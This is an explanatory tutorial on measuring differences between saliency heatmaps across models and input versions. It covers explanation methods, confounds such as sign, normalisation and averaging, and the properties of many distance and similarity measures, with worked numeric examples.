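# Measuring the distance between saliency heatmaps across models and input versions

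## What a heatmap shows and what two heatmaps can be compared for

A saliency heatmap is an array of numbers that score each part of a machine-learning model's input for its importance to the model's output. The parts are pixels or patches of pixels in a photograph, and voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels, in a medical scan. People usually view the array as a colour overlay, with warm colours for high scores. Some people also call the heatmap an attribution map or a relevance map.

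The main reason to compute a heatmap is that a model can give right answers for bad reasons. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that identified horses by watermarks on the pictures rather than by the animals. Its accuracy on similar pictures would not have exposed this, but a heatmap with all its heat on the watermark would have.

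A classifier can give "dog" a high score on a sharp photograph of a dog and a cat on a lawn, and again on a blurred copy, while relying on different parts of the picture each time. Two classifiers that both label the sharp photograph "dog" may also rely on different parts of it. To check, researchers compute a heatmap for each case and apply a distance measure, a formula that turns the two heatmaps into one number for how different they are.

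### From a class score to a heatmap

A trained image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a score for each class. An explanation method takes the model, an image and one class, and calculates how much each part of the image matters to that class's score. The result is a heatmap, written h_f(x) for model f and input x. Four explanation methods account for most comparisons in this field.

Gradient saliency is the simplest method. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the derivative of a class score, such as the score for "dog", with respect to every pixel of a given image. They took the absolute value and kept the largest one across the colour channels. A high value marks a pixel where a small change would move the class score a lot.

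*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses gradients from deeper in the network. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, and each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid that records where its pattern occurs. For each feature map in the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the map and uses that average as the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero.

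LIME does not need access to the network's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divided the photograph into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), greyed out random sets of them, and recorded the class score for each altered copy. They then fitted a linear model to these scores, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. Each patch's heat is its weight in that linear model.

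Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score among the input pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes how to pass the score backwards through the network. Each neuron's share goes to the neurons that fed it, for instance in proportion to what they contributed. The total stays constant from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the score.

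| Method | Sign of the scores | Resolution | Randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Magnitude only, in the original version | One score per pixel | None for a fixed model and image |
| Grad-CAM | Zero or positive | One score per cell of a coarse grid, 14 × 14 in the networks VGG and AlexNet | None for a fixed model and image |
| LIME | For or against the class | One score per superpixel | Varies with the random sets of patches |
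| LRP | For or against the class, or positive only, depending on the rule | One score per pixel or voxel | None for a fixed model and image |

Two studies can both report "LRP heatmaps" that show rather different things, because Bach and colleagues defined LRP by a set of constraints that many different rules satisfy. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, explained a classifier of brain scans using a setting that lets only positive contributions through. The LRP maps in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* run from −1 to 1, with negative values for pixels that count against the class.

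The literature disagrees somewhat about LIME's randomness. Ribeiro and colleagues thought their method fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives little weight to distant samples. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) presents evidence that LIME explanations carry several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Two LIME runs on the same sharp photograph with the same classifier can differ. That difference is an example of a noise floor, the distance that appears when nothing of interest has changed. A distance between the heatmaps for the sharp and blurred copies means little unless it exceeds the noise floor.

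### Three things to compare

Suppose f is the classifier, x the sharp photograph and x′ the blurred copy. The distance d(h_f(x), h_f(x′)) compares the same model's heatmaps for the two inputs. A researcher can use it to test whether f relies on the same parts of the scene once the fine detail is gone. The weights of f are unchanged, so the distance comes from the blur, apart from any randomness in the explanation method. A change in the heatmap does not necessarily mean that f switched to a different strategy, because the heatmap may no longer highlight the dog's eyes simply because the blur removed them.

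Given a second classifier g, the distance d(h_f(x), h_g(x)) compares the two models' heatmaps for the same input. We can use it to ask whether f and g use the same evidence for the same photograph. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) made this comparison to study compression. They stored the weights of five kinds of image classifier with 8 or 4 bits per number instead of full precision, then compared the heatmaps of each compressed model and its original on the same images.

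Sometimes both the model and the input change. Tinauer and colleagues prepared brain scans in eight ways, with some versions showing only the brain and some reduced to black and white, and trained the same network design from scratch on each version. They then compared heatmaps across models, computing each model's heatmaps on the kind of scan it was trained on. In the running example, g would be a classifier trained on blurred photographs, and the distance would be d(h_f(x), h_g(x′)). This comparison suits someone who is choosing how to prepare images and wants to know whether the choice changes the evidence the classifier uses.

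The trouble is that the number has two causes. Adding and subtracting the heatmap of f on the blurred copy shows them:

h_f(x) − h_g(x′) = [h_f(x) − h_f(x′)] + [h_f(x′) − h_g(x′)]

The first bracket is the effect of the blur on f, and the second is the effect of replacing f with g on the blurred copy. A reader can't tell from a large distance which bracket produced it, and a small distance may result from two large effects that cancel. Suppose each heatmap has two cells, the dog's face and its outline. If h_f(x) = (1, 0), h_f(x′) = (0, 1) and h_g(x′) = (1, 0), then the blur moved all of f's heat from the face to the outline, the change of model moved it all back, and the distance between h_f(x) and h_g(x′) is zero.

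One could partly separate the effects of the blur and the model by also computing the crossed heatmaps, f on the blurred copy and g on the sharp one. But each model would then process a kind of image absent from its training data, and its heatmap may be erratic for that reason alone. The shares assigned to the blur and to the model can also differ depending on whether the comparison goes through h_g(x) or h_f(x′). In addition, two networks with different random starting weights can end up different even when trained on identical data. Tinauer and colleagues limited this variation by pairing runs that had the same starting weights and the same sampling of the data.

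### Choices that come before the distance

Before applying a distance formula, a researcher chooses an explanation method, a class to explain, a common grid, a treatment of sign, a normalisation, and an order of averaging, any of which can change the result.

A linear model, f(x) = w·x, shows most clearly how much the explanation method matters. It multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Its gradient heatmap is w whatever the input, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, so the sharp and blurred photographs get identical heatmaps and the distance between them is zero. Another common method multiplies the gradient by the input. The heatmap is then w_i·x_i at each pixel i, and it changes wherever blurring changed a pixel that carries weight, even though the model applied the same rule to both photographs. Both results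 are valid, because the gradient measures sensitivity, or how much changing a pixel would move the score, while the product measures contribution, or how much the pixel added to the score. Böhle and colleagues make the same distinction between gradient-based methods and LRP.

The class being explained matters just as much. Selvaraju and colleagues show two Grad-CAM heatmaps from the same model for one photograph of a cat and a dog. The heatmap for "tiger cat" covers only the cat and the one for "boxer" covers only the dog, so they hardly overlap. If blurring changes the model's top prediction from dog to cat, and the researcher explains the top prediction each time, the distance between the heatmaps will be large mostly because they explain different classes. Böhle and colleagues avoided this by explaining the class "Alzheimer's disease" for every scan, including those of healthy people.

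A distance computed cell by cell also needs the cells of the two heatmaps to correspond. Blurring an image leaves everything in place, but after a crop or a rotation the heatmap has to be moved back into alignment with the original first. Grad-CAM's coarse grid usually needs enlarging; Selvaraju and colleagues interpolated it to the size of the image before combining it with a finer map. LIME's superpixels come from the image itself, so a blurred copy can break up into different patches than the sharp original. Researchers usually warp brain scans onto a standard template, as Tinauer and colleagues did, so that a given voxel falls in roughly the same part of every brain.

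The effects of sign and normalisation depend on the distance measure. A researcher can keep positive and negative scores apart, take absolute values, or discard the negatives. Tinauer and colleagues rescaled each heatmap by its minimum and maximum, whereas Adebayo and colleagues scaled theirs to between −1 and 1 and conceded that this may ignore peculiarities of some methods. One such peculiarity is that the sum of an LRP heatmap changes with the class score. If blurring halves the "dog" score, the sum also halves, but rescaling both maps to the same range hides the change.

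Most studies use many images and report one number, so they also have to choose when to average. They can average the heatmaps and take one distance between the averages, or take a distance for each image and average those. A simple example has two photographs, heatmaps with one cell for the left half and one for the right, and a distance equal to the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding cells.

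| | Sharp | Blurred | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Photograph 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Average heatmap | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | 0 |

The average of the distances is 2, the highest value possible for non-negative heatmaps that sum to 1, but the distance between the averages is 0. Blurring moved all the heat in both photographs, and averaging the heatmaps before measuring the distance hides that change.

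For distances of this type, which measure the size of the difference between two arrays, averaging the heatmaps first can only lower the result or leave it unchanged. This is not true of correlation. Suppose the sharp and blurred heatmaps are (10, 0) and (1, 0) for one photograph, and (0, 1) and (0, 10) for the other. The correlation is 1 for each photograph, but the average sharp and blurred heatmaps are (5, 0.5) and (0.5, 5), which have a correlation of −1.

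There is still a case for averaging heatmaps before comparing them, because random noise in single heatmaps cancels in the average, while it keeps every per-image distance above zero even if nothing systematic has changed. But an average heatmap only makes sense where a cell means the same thing in every image. In ordinary photographs, a dog may be anywhere in the frame, so averaging blurs the heat across it. Brain scans on a common template are better suited to averaging, and Böhle and colleagues averaged theirs by group. Even there, they found two patients whose heat lay in quite different places, mainly the temporal lobe in one and largely frontal areas in the other, although the network classed both as Alzheimer's cases with a score above 90%. Rabbi and colleagues computed similarity for each image and then averaged the results. Tinauer and colleagues describe both mean heatmaps and distances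 in their methods section, but it is unclear whether they computed the distances from single scans or from the means.

### Similar heatmaps and faithful heatmaps

A distance measures how much two heatmaps differ. It does not measure faithfulness, which is the degree to which a heatmap marks what actually drives its model's output. Two heatmaps can be similar even if neither is faithful.

Adebayo and colleagues deliberately produced such pairs by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new heatmaps with the originals. Gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals on the backward pass, stayed the same no matter how many layers they randomized. A researcher who used guided backpropagation to compare a trained classifier with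 a randomized one would therefore find a near-perfect match, even though the two models have no learned weights in common. The paper also shows that these heatmaps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model. An edge detector would also give different results for the sharp and the blurred photograph, because blurring softens edges. A method that behaves like an edge detector can therefore produce a large distance that reflects only the change in the photograph.

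Heatmaps can also differ widely while their faithfulness scores stay close. Rabbi and colleagues compared LIME heatmaps from full-precision and 4-bit versions of EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier, and found an average correlation of only 0.109. To test faithfulness, they blacked out the regions each heatmap ranked highest and tracked the fall in the model's confidence (deletion), then uncovered the same regions on a heavily blurred copy of the image and tracked the rise (insertion). The gap between the insertion and deletion scores, which grows with faithfulness, was 0.156 at full precision and 0.141 at 4 bits. By this measure, the two heatmaps are about equally faithful to their own models, but neither is very faithful. LIME on VGG19, another classifier in the study, reached 0.425 at full precision. When both heatmaps are only weakly faithful, some of the disagreement between them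 may be noise in the explanations rather than a change in the evidence the models use.

Even a faithful heatmap shows only which parts of an image mattered to the model, not which properties of those parts it used. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro". No selection of patches can explain that label, because the tone is everywhere. Böhle and colleagues note that heat on a region of a brain scan does not show whether the network responded to shrinkage there or to shape. Similarly, a classifier might recognise the dog's head by the texture of its fur in the sharp photograph and by its outline in the blurred copy. Both heatmaps would highlight the head, and the distance between them could be close to zero.

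## Measures that compare cells, ranks or top regions

Once two heatmaps lie on the same grid, each is a list with one number per cell, u = (u_1, …, u_n) and v = (v_1, …, v_n). The simplest distance measures compare each cell of one heatmap with the same cell of the other. Many of them come from research on eye movements, where a "saliency map" is a prediction of where people will look. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) analysed eight ways of scoring such predictions against recorded gaze. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (Amorim, Abreu and colleagues, 2023) applied most of the same formulas to heatmaps from classifiers of tissue images.

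Five heatmaps, each a strip of eight cells, show how the measures behave. Let A = (.7, .2, .1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). B, C and D are copies of A shifted right by one, three and five cells. E = (.4, .3, .2, .1, 0, 0, 0, 0) has its hottest cell in the same place as A, but its heat is more spread out.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | A and D | A and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | 1.40 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
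| L2 distance | 0.87 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| RMSE | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.08 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0.87 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.44 | −0.56 | −0.56 | 0.93 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.44 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.90 |
| Histogram intersection (SIM) | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Weighted Jaccard distance | 0.82 | 1 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence from A, in bits | infinite | infinite | infinite | 0.35 |
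| Jensen-Shannon divergence, in bits | 0.52 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| IoU of the two hottest cells | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The columns for C and D are identical, although D's heat is two cells further from A's. Any measure that stays the same when the cells of both heatmaps are shuffled in the same way must give the same distance from A to C as from A to D. This is because shuffling cells 4 to 8 can turn C into D without changing A, where those cells are all empty. Earth mover's distance and SSIM, by contrast, depend on how the cells are arranged.

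### Differences in each cell

L1(u, v) = Σ |u_i − v_i|

L2(u, v) = √( Σ (u_i − v_i)² )

RMSE(u, v) = L2(u, v) / √n

L1, or Manhattan distance, adds up the absolute differences between matching cells. L2, or Euclidean distance, squares the differences before adding them and takes the square root of the sum, so one large difference counts for more than several small ones with the same total. RMSE (root mean square error) is L2 divided by the square root of the number of cells. All three stay the same when the same amount is added to the same cell of both heatmaps, but change when only one heatmap is rescaled.

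L1, L2 and RMSE respond differently to grid size. Adding 92 empty cells to A and B does not change L1 or L2 but reduces the RMSE from 0.31 to 0.09. Splitting each pixel into four and rescaling the heatmaps to sum to 1 does not change L1 but halves L2. The L2 distance between two 14 × 14 Grad-CAM heatmaps is therefore not comparable with the L2 distance between the same heatmaps enlarged to the size of the photograph.

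L1, L2 and RMSE are true metrics. A metric is never negative, is zero only for identical heatmaps, and is the same in both directions. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The triangle inequality matters when both the input and the model change, because it guarantees

d(h_f(x), h_g(x′)) ≤ d(h_f(x), h_f(x′)) + d(h_f(x′), h_g(x′)).

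In words, the combined distance can't exceed the distance due to the blur plus the distance due to the change of model.

Squared L2 lacks this guarantee. If the two-cell heatmaps of the dog's face and outline are now h_f(x) = (1, 0), h_f(x′) = (½, ½) and h_g(x′) = (0, 1), the squared distance is ½ for the blur and ½ for the change of model, but 2 for both. *Explainers in the Wild* (2021) uses squared L2 to compare explanations of a clean photograph and a distorted copy. Distortion can change the superpixels, so the method first gives every pixel the score of its superpixel. It then sums the squared differences between pixels and averages the sums over the explained classes. The result is fine for ranking distortions by their effect, since squaring preserves order, but adding such distances together would be misleading.

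### Cosine and Pearson correlation

cos(u, v) = Σ u_i v_i / ( √Σ u_i² · √Σ v_i² )

r(u, v) = Σ (u_i − ū)(v_i − v̄) / ( √Σ (u_i − ū)² · √Σ (v_i − v̄)² )

Here ū and v̄ are the mean values of the two heatmaps. Multiplying either heatmap by a positive number does not change their cosine similarity. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of the heatmaps after subtracting each one's mean, so adding a constant to every cell does not change it either. If blurring halves a heatmap's score in every cell, both measures equal 1 between the original and halved heatmaps, which indicates perfect agreement.

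Researchers often turn a similarity into a distance by subtracting it from 1. Neither 1 − cos nor 1 − r satisfies the triangle inequality. In the face-and-outline example, 1 − cos is 0.29 for the blur and for the change of model separately, but 1 for both changes together, which is more than the sum of the two. Solo (2019), in *Pearson Distance is not a Distance*, proves that 1 − r fails too, and points out that this can make clustering incoherent, because two models could each be close to a third but far from each other.

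Taking a square root solves the problem. If both heatmaps have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then

Σ (u_i − v_i)² = 2n(1 − r),

so 1 − r is a squared L2 distance up to a constant, and √(1 − r) is a plain one. van Dongen and Enright (2012), in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*, derive square-root versions for all three similarities in their title. Strictly, these are metrics only between standardised heatmaps, because a heatmap and its double are at distance zero.

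Pearson correlation also depends on how much empty background the two heatmaps share. For A and B, on a grid of n cells,

r = (0.16 − 1/n) / (0.54 − 1/n),

where 0.16 is the sum of the products of corresponding cells and 0.54 is the sum of squares of either heatmap. With eight cells this gives 0.08. With 92 more empty cells it gives 0.28, although neither heatmap's heat has moved. The extra cells pull both means towards zero, and because they are below average in both heatmaps, they count as agreement. As the background grows, r approaches the cosine similarity of 0.30, which doesn't depend on empty cells at all.

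The same thing happens in microscopy when researchers correlate the brightness of two dyes. *Quantifying Colocalization* describes a cartoon cell with one dye in the nucleus and the other in the surrounding cytoplasm. The correlation is −1 within the cell, but including the empty pixels outside the cell weakens it to a magnitude of 0.483. Similarly, a correlation over a whole brain scan, including the air around the head, can differ a lot from one over brain voxels only, so a paper needs to report which it used.

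### Ranks

Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of ranks: the researcher replaces each score with its position in the order from coldest to hottest, then applies the formula for r. Kendall correlation looks at pairs of cells. If N₊ is the number of pairs that both heatmaps put in the same order, and N₋ the number they put in opposite orders, then without ties

τ = (N₊ − N₋) / (n(n − 1)/2).

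Spearman's correlation and Kendall's τ stay the same under any change to the scores that preserves their order, such as squaring every score in a non-negative heatmap. As with Pearson, √(1 − Spearman) is a metric on rankings. If there are no ties, 1 − τ is a metric without the square root, because it is proportional to the number of pairs in opposite orders, which is itself a metric.

Heatmaps often have ties, because methods such as Grad-CAM set many cells to exactly zero. The table above uses average ranks for tied cells and the version of Kendall's tau that corrects for ties. Because four cells are empty in both maps, the Spearman correlation of A and B is 0.44 even though A's hottest cell is empty in B. Adding 92 more cells that are empty in both raises the correlation to 0.66.

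Some code breaks ties by position instead, so the leftmost empty cell gets the lowest rank and the next one the second lowest. The correlation of A with B then drops from 0.44 to 0.10. The correlations with C and D, both −0.56 before, become −0.98 and −0.62. The gap between C and D comes entirely from the arbitrary order of the zeros, so it isn't evidence that the measure responds to location.

Near-ties cause a milder form of the same problem, because noise decides which of two almost equal cells ranks higher. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces how features inside an image-generating model influence one another, compared predicted with measured influence. The median Pearson correlation was 0.76 for features in the model's text stream and 0.78 for those in its image stream, but the Spearman correlations were 0.56 and 0.69. The paper attributes the lower Spearman correlation for text to pairs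 with low and middling influence, whose order is mostly noise. Predicted and measured values agreed well for the strong influences, which dominate Pearson. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) combines ranks with Pearson. It ranks the regions within each image, averages the ranks over the dataset, and applies Pearson to the averages without ranking them again, so a tiny gap between two regions' average ranks stays tiny.

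A researcher who cares mainly about the hottest cells can use rank-biased overlap (RBO). It takes the share of cells that two rankings have in common among their top one, top two, top three and so on, then averages these shares, giving less weight to each larger group. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports RBO alongside Spearman and Kendall correlations to compare the scores that different methods give to training documents.

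### Heat as a distribution

If a heatmap has no negative scores, dividing it by its sum turns it into a probability distribution, in which each cell's value is its share of the total heat. In the measures below, p and q are two heatmaps scaled this way. The scaling removes any difference in total heat, and cells that are zero in both heatmaps have no effect on these measures.

Histogram intersection, which the eye-movement literature calls SIM, adds up the heat the two distributions share:

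SIM(p, q) = Σ min(p_i, q_i)

Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, show that SIM is L1 in another form. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference, so

Σ min(p_i, q_i) = ½ Σ (p_i + q_i − |p_i − q_i|) = ½(1 + 1) − ½ Σ |p_i − q_i| = 1 − ½ L1(p, q).

For A and B, 1 − 1.4/2 = 0.3, as in the table. It follows that 1 − SIM is a true metric.

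Weighted Jaccard distance divides the shared heat by the sum of the larger values:

d_WJ(u, v) = 1 − Σ min(u_i, v_i) / Σ max(u_i, v_i)

Multiplying both heatmaps by the same positive number does not change the weighted Jaccard distance. For heatmaps that sum to 1, it equals 2·L1/(2 + L1), which increases with L1. It is a metric for all non-negative heatmaps, whatever their sums. This follows from a theorem by Kosub, which *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices* (2026) restates and extends.

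When heatmaps sum to 1, L1, SIM and weighted Jaccard all put pairs in the same order, so a paper that reports all three gives the same ordering three times. Costa, Moura and Alvim (2026) included L1 and weighted Jaccard among twelve measures in *How Can One Choose the Best CAM-Based Explainability Method*, but they scaled each heatmap to the range 0 to 1 rather than to a sum of 1, so the two measures can order pairs differently.

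Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence comes from information theory:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is not a metric. Its value depends on direction, and it is infinite whenever q is zero in a cell where p is not, as *Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2023) notes. It is 0.35 bits from A to E but infinite from E to A, because the fourth cell holds a tenth of E's heat and none of A's.

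To avoid infinities, researchers add a tiny constant to q, but the result then depends largely on that constant. The divergence from A to B is 35.6 bits with the constant Bylinskii and colleagues used, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and 13.1 bits with one millionth. In their gaze data, a prediction based on a single real observer had a KL divergence of 6.19 from the combined gaze of all observers, because the observer's map had zeros where other people looked. A uniform map scored much better, at 2.09. Under SIM, the observer's map scored better, with 0.38 against 0.33 for the uniform map.

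Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the zeros by comparing each distribution with their average, m = ½(p + q):

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds 1 bit (log 2), even for heatmaps with no overlap. *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) notes that its square root is a metric. The divergence itself violates the triangle inequality in the face-and-outline example, where each step is 0.31 bits but both together are 1 bit. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) gives a counterexample with the same values.

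The JS divergence and its square root are easy to confuse. Costa and colleagues use the root, which is 0.72 for A and B. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) defines its similarity as 1 minus the divergence, and the divergence for the same pair is 0.52. But the paper's reported figures don't fit this definition. It also reports a chi-square similarity, 1 − Σ (p_i − q_i)²/(p_i + q_i), and the JS divergence in bits cannot exceed half that sum. For one model on chest X-rays, half the sum is 0.063, but the reported JS similarity implies a divergence of 0.179. The JS figures may have been calculated from the root with natural logarithms, which would fit.

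That X-ray result is interesting for another reason. The paper compared the model's heatmaps with maps of where people looked, and found a JS similarity of 0.82 but a Pearson correlation of −0.01. It concludes that the model found the right region but distributed heat within it differently from the human viewers. I̶f̶ two maps really shared a small region and left the rest of the image empty, though, the empty background would tend to push the Pearson correlation up. Another explanation is that both maps spread their heat over most of the image. For example, take

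P = (.15, .10, .15, .10, .15, .10, .15, .10)

Q = (.15, .15, .10, .10, .15, .15, .10, .10)

The two heatmaps have a SIM of 0.9 and a Pearson correlation of exactly 0, yet neither heatmap highlights any region. A few very hot pixels could also distort the correlation while holding too little of the total heat to affect the JS similarity much.

### Overlap of the hottest regions

Top-region overlap ignores everything except which cells are hottest. The researcher marks a set of top cells in each heatmap, S and T, and computes the intersection over union:

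IoU(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

IoU stays the same as long as the same cells stay on top. A and E have the same two hottest cells, so their IoU is 1 even though their spread differs. The Jaccard distance, 1 − IoU, is a metric on sets of cells but not on heatmaps, because different heatmaps such as A and E can have distance 0. Some papers instead report the F1 score, which equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU) and therefore ranks pairs of heatmaps in the same order.

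Two unrelated heatmaps will overlap somewhat by chance. Suppose S and T each contain a share p of the n cells, chosen at random. Each of the pn cells in S has probability p of also being in T, so the expected intersection is p²n. The union is the two sets minus their intersection, 2pn − p²n. Dividing gives

chance IoU ≈ p²n / (2pn − p²n) = p / (2 − p).

| Share of cells in each set | Chance IoU |
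|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.11 |
| 40% | 0.25 |

An IoU of 0.25 is about five times the chance level for the top 10% of cells, but equal to it for the top 40%. The formula for the chance level is approximate because it divides the average intersection by the average union instead of averaging the ratio itself. For two cells out of eight, the formula gives 0.14 and the exact average is 0.18, but on a grid of thousands of cells the gap is negligible. *Structure-informed functional connectivity driven by identifiable and state-specific control regions*, a study of brain networks, gives the exact probability of each possible overlap. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* develops significance tests that compare an observed overlap with what independent sets would produce.

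Heatmaps of unrelated images make a stricter baseline than random sets of cells, because real heatmaps tend to be smooth and may favour the centre of the image. In the gaze data of Bylinskii and colleagues, a map from a different photograph had an average Pearson correlation of 0.20 with the correct one, while a uniform map scored 0.

The chance-level formula p/(2 − p) applies only if "top 10%" means the hottest tenth of the cells. Some researchers instead take the smallest set of cells that holds a given share of the relevance. For a 70% share, that set is cell 1 for A and cells 1 and 2 for E, so the IoU is 0.5. These sets cover 1/8 and 2/8 of the grid. For random sets that cover shares a and b of the grid, the chance level is about ab/(a + b − ab), which is 0.09 here. Putting 0.7 into p/(2 − p) would give 0.54 and make it look as if A and E overlap less than random heatmaps.

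A third option is to keep every cell above some fraction of the maximum. Costa and colleagues drew a box around the cells above this threshold and compared it with a hand-drawn box around a chihuahua. For one photograph, the best IoUs were 0.84 at a threshold of 0.1 and 0.82 at 0.2. But the best threshold varied between images and explanation methods, and thresholding discards information about the heat, so they switched to measures that use the whole heatmap.

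Ties among zeros can affect the IoU if the top set is larger than the number of non-zero cells. The top half of the strip is four cells, but A and B have only three non-zero cells each. If the code fills the fourth place with the leftmost zero cell, it adds cell 4 to A's set and cell 1 to B's. Both sets are then cells 1 to 4, and the IoU is 1. If it adds the rightmost zero cell instead, the IoU is 0.6.

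### Sign and scale

Distribution measures need non-negative scores, so a researcher has to remove any negative values from the heatmaps first, and the choice of method can reverse the result. Suppose F = (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and G = (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), so each nonzero cell counts for the class in one heatmap and against it in the other. Their Pearson correlation is −1. Taking absolute values makes the heatmaps identical, with a correlation of 1, while setting negatives to zero leaves them with no overlap and a SIM of 0.

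Adebayo and colleagues computed Spearman correlations both with and without absolute values. Amorim and colleagues used eight explanation methods, some of which produced only magnitudes while others produced signed scores. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* sets negative values to zero because human gaze maps have nothing that corresponds to evidence against a class. The paper acknowledges that its comparison therefore covers only the evidence in favour.

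Min-max scaling subtracts a heatmap's lowest score from every score and divides by the range, so that the scores run from 0 to 1. It changes L1 and L2 distances but not Pearson, Spearman or Kendall correlations. When A and E are each scaled to sum to 1, they differ most in cell 1 (0.7 against 0.4). After min-max scaling, cell 1 is 1 in both and adds nothing to the L1 distance, but the total rises from 0.60 to 1.07. Because the scale depends on the two most extreme cells, one stray hot pixel can shrink every other score. In a nearly uniform heatmap, the scaling stretches small random variations to the full range.

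Min-max scaling also gives positive values to the zero cells of signed heatmaps. Let U = (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and V = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1), which have no nonzero cells in common. Scaling moves every zero to 0.5, and dividing by the sum then gives each of these cells 1/8 of the map's total. The SIM of U and V is therefore 0.75, but it is 0 if negative values are set to zero before scaling.

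## Measures that take position and shape into account

Measures that use the layout of the grid can give C and D different distances from A. Some compare small neighbourhoods of the two heatmaps, and others calculate how far heat has to move to turn one heatmap into the other.

### SSIM

Engineers use the structural similarity index (SSIM) to judge how far a processed picture has departed from the original. It compares two images through a small window that slides across both. Within one window, let μ_u and μ_v be the mean scores of the two heatmaps, σ_u and σ_v their standard deviations, and σ_uv their covariance. *Understanding SSIM* (2020), a critical analysis of the index, sets out its three factors:

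l = (2μ_u μ_v + C₁) / (μ_u² + μ_v² + C₁)

c = (2σ_u σ_v + C₂) / (σ_u² + σ_v² + C₂)

s = (σ_uv + C₃) / (σ_u σ_v + C₃)

The factor l compares the average heat in the window, and c compares how much the heat varies there. Without its constant, s is the Pearson correlation inside the window, so it is negative where one heatmap rises as the other falls. The constants prevent division by zero. Setting C₃ = C₂/2 makes the top of c cancel the bottom of s except for a factor of 2, and the product of all three becomes

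SSIM = (2μ_u μ_v + C₁)(2σ_uv + C₂) / ( (μ_u² + μ_v² + C₁)(σ_u² + σ_v² + C₂) ).

Averaging this over all windows gives the mean SSIM, or MSSIM, which many papers call SSIM. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) notes that the result is the same whichever image comes first, lies between −1 and 1, and equals 1 only for identical images. According to *Understanding SSIM*, SSIM is not presented as a metric, although √(1 − l) and √(1 − c·s) both satisfy the triangle inequality.

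If a window is empty in both heatmaps, every mean, variance and covariance in it is zero. Only the constants remain:

SSIM = (C₁ · C₂) / (C₁ · C₂) = 1.

A window that is empty in both heatmaps gets an SSIM of 1, the score for perfect agreement. If a share e of the windows is empty in both and the rest have an average SSIM of m, then MSSIM = e + (1 − e)m. Two sparse heatmaps can therefore have an MSSIM close to 1 even if m is zero.

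The eight-cell strips show how large this effect can be. The table uses windows of three cells with equal weights, C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009. The second row adds 92 cells that are empty in every heatmap.

| MSSIM | A and B | A and C | A and D | A and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cells | 0.37 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| 100 cells | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A and D have no hot cell in common, yet they score 0.92 on the longer strip because 90 of its 98 windows are empty in both. A blank heatmap scores 0.97 with A, higher than B, which is a copy of A shifted by one cell. Averaging only over windows that contain heat in at least one heatmap fixes this and lowers the score for A and D to 0.01. Empty windows may also be why Tinauer and colleagues found an MSSIM of 0.87 for one pair of models whose heatmaps had a Pearson correlation of 0.08, though the scores alone can't confirm it.

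SSIM responds to how cells are arranged, but its value doesn't track distance. On the short strip, C scores slightly lower than D even though C's heat is closer to A's. Some windows contain both the falling end of A's heat and the rising start of C's, which makes the covariance in those windows negative. No window contains heat from both A and D.

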